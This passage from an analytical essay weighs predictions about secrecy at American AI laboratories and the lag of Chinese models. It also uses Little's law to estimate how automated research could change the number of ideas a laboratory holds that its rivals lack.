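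He also expected leading American laboratories to pull far ahead of open models if they kept their secrets. On Epoch's index, the average lag has grown only from three months to four. This doesn't refute him, because the gap would also be small if the secrets had leaked. Only evidence about particular ideas, such as dated experiments or marked documents, could show whether they did.

He was largely right that American laboratories would keep publishing less. But DeepSeek and Moonshot have published important methods, so useful ideas now also travel from China to the United States. His argument barely accounts for this flow, which reduces the total advantage from secrecy.

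It is too early to judge Dean's main prediction, the theft of a leading model's weights in early 2027. The six-month lag in his scenario is close to what researchers measured in 2026, but he meant a lag behind the models American companies use internally, which outsiders can't test. He also expected China to begin merging its AI companies into one national project around the middle of 2026, but Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI were still presenting separate models in the second half of the year.

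The evidence for the opposing view is mixed as well. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with much less compute, so the shortage has held them back less than a simple calculation would predict. But K3's poor results on software exploits suggest that they may be further behind on hard tasks than general benchmarks show. The rapid changes at the top of Epoch's index fit the claim that advantages are short-lived, but the index compares whole models, and specific knowledge, such as how to keep a very large training run stable, could stay valuable through several generations of them.

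### Does automated research create more secrets?

Laboratories increasingly use their own models to help with research. According to the Epoch AI essay of April 2026, the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, though that was likely to change within a few years. A company with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers, which could widen its lead even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

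More research does not automatically mean more secrets, because ideas keep leaving the laboratory. Little's law, a standard result from the study of queues, gives the average number of ideas a laboratory has that a rival lacks:

N = aW

Here a is the number of useful ideas the laboratory finds each year, and W is the average wait, in years, before the rival gets one. In the invented case without publication, W is 4.8 months, or 0.4 years, so a laboratory that finds 20 ideas a year has eight that its rival lacks. If automation doubles its output and W stays the same, it has 16.

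But the rival can automate its research too. If that raises the rate of rediscovery from 1 to 2, the wait falls to 3.4 months and the stock to about 11 ideas. However, a laboratory that needs fewer human researchers can restrict access to its work. Dean expects the number of people with access to fall from about 2,000 to 200 in 2027. If this cut the rate for staff moves from 1 to 0.1 and left rediscovery at 1 and theft at 0.5, the wait would rise to 7.5 months and the stock to 25 ideas. The result depends on whether rivals automate as fast as the leader and on how many people still need to know each idea.

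Nobody outside the laboratories can count their unpublished ideas. The speed-up that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining is one indirect clue. A growing stock of secrets could explain it, but more chips or better data could explain it just as well, and it doesn't show that automated research played a part.

Automation could also make stolen weights much more valuable. Aschenbrenner's greatest fear was that China would steal a model that could do AI research by itself. An ordinary stolen model goes out of date, but this one could keep producing ideas, which would raise the thief's rate of rediscovery for every later idea. The size of the increase would depend on how many copies the thief had enough chips to run.
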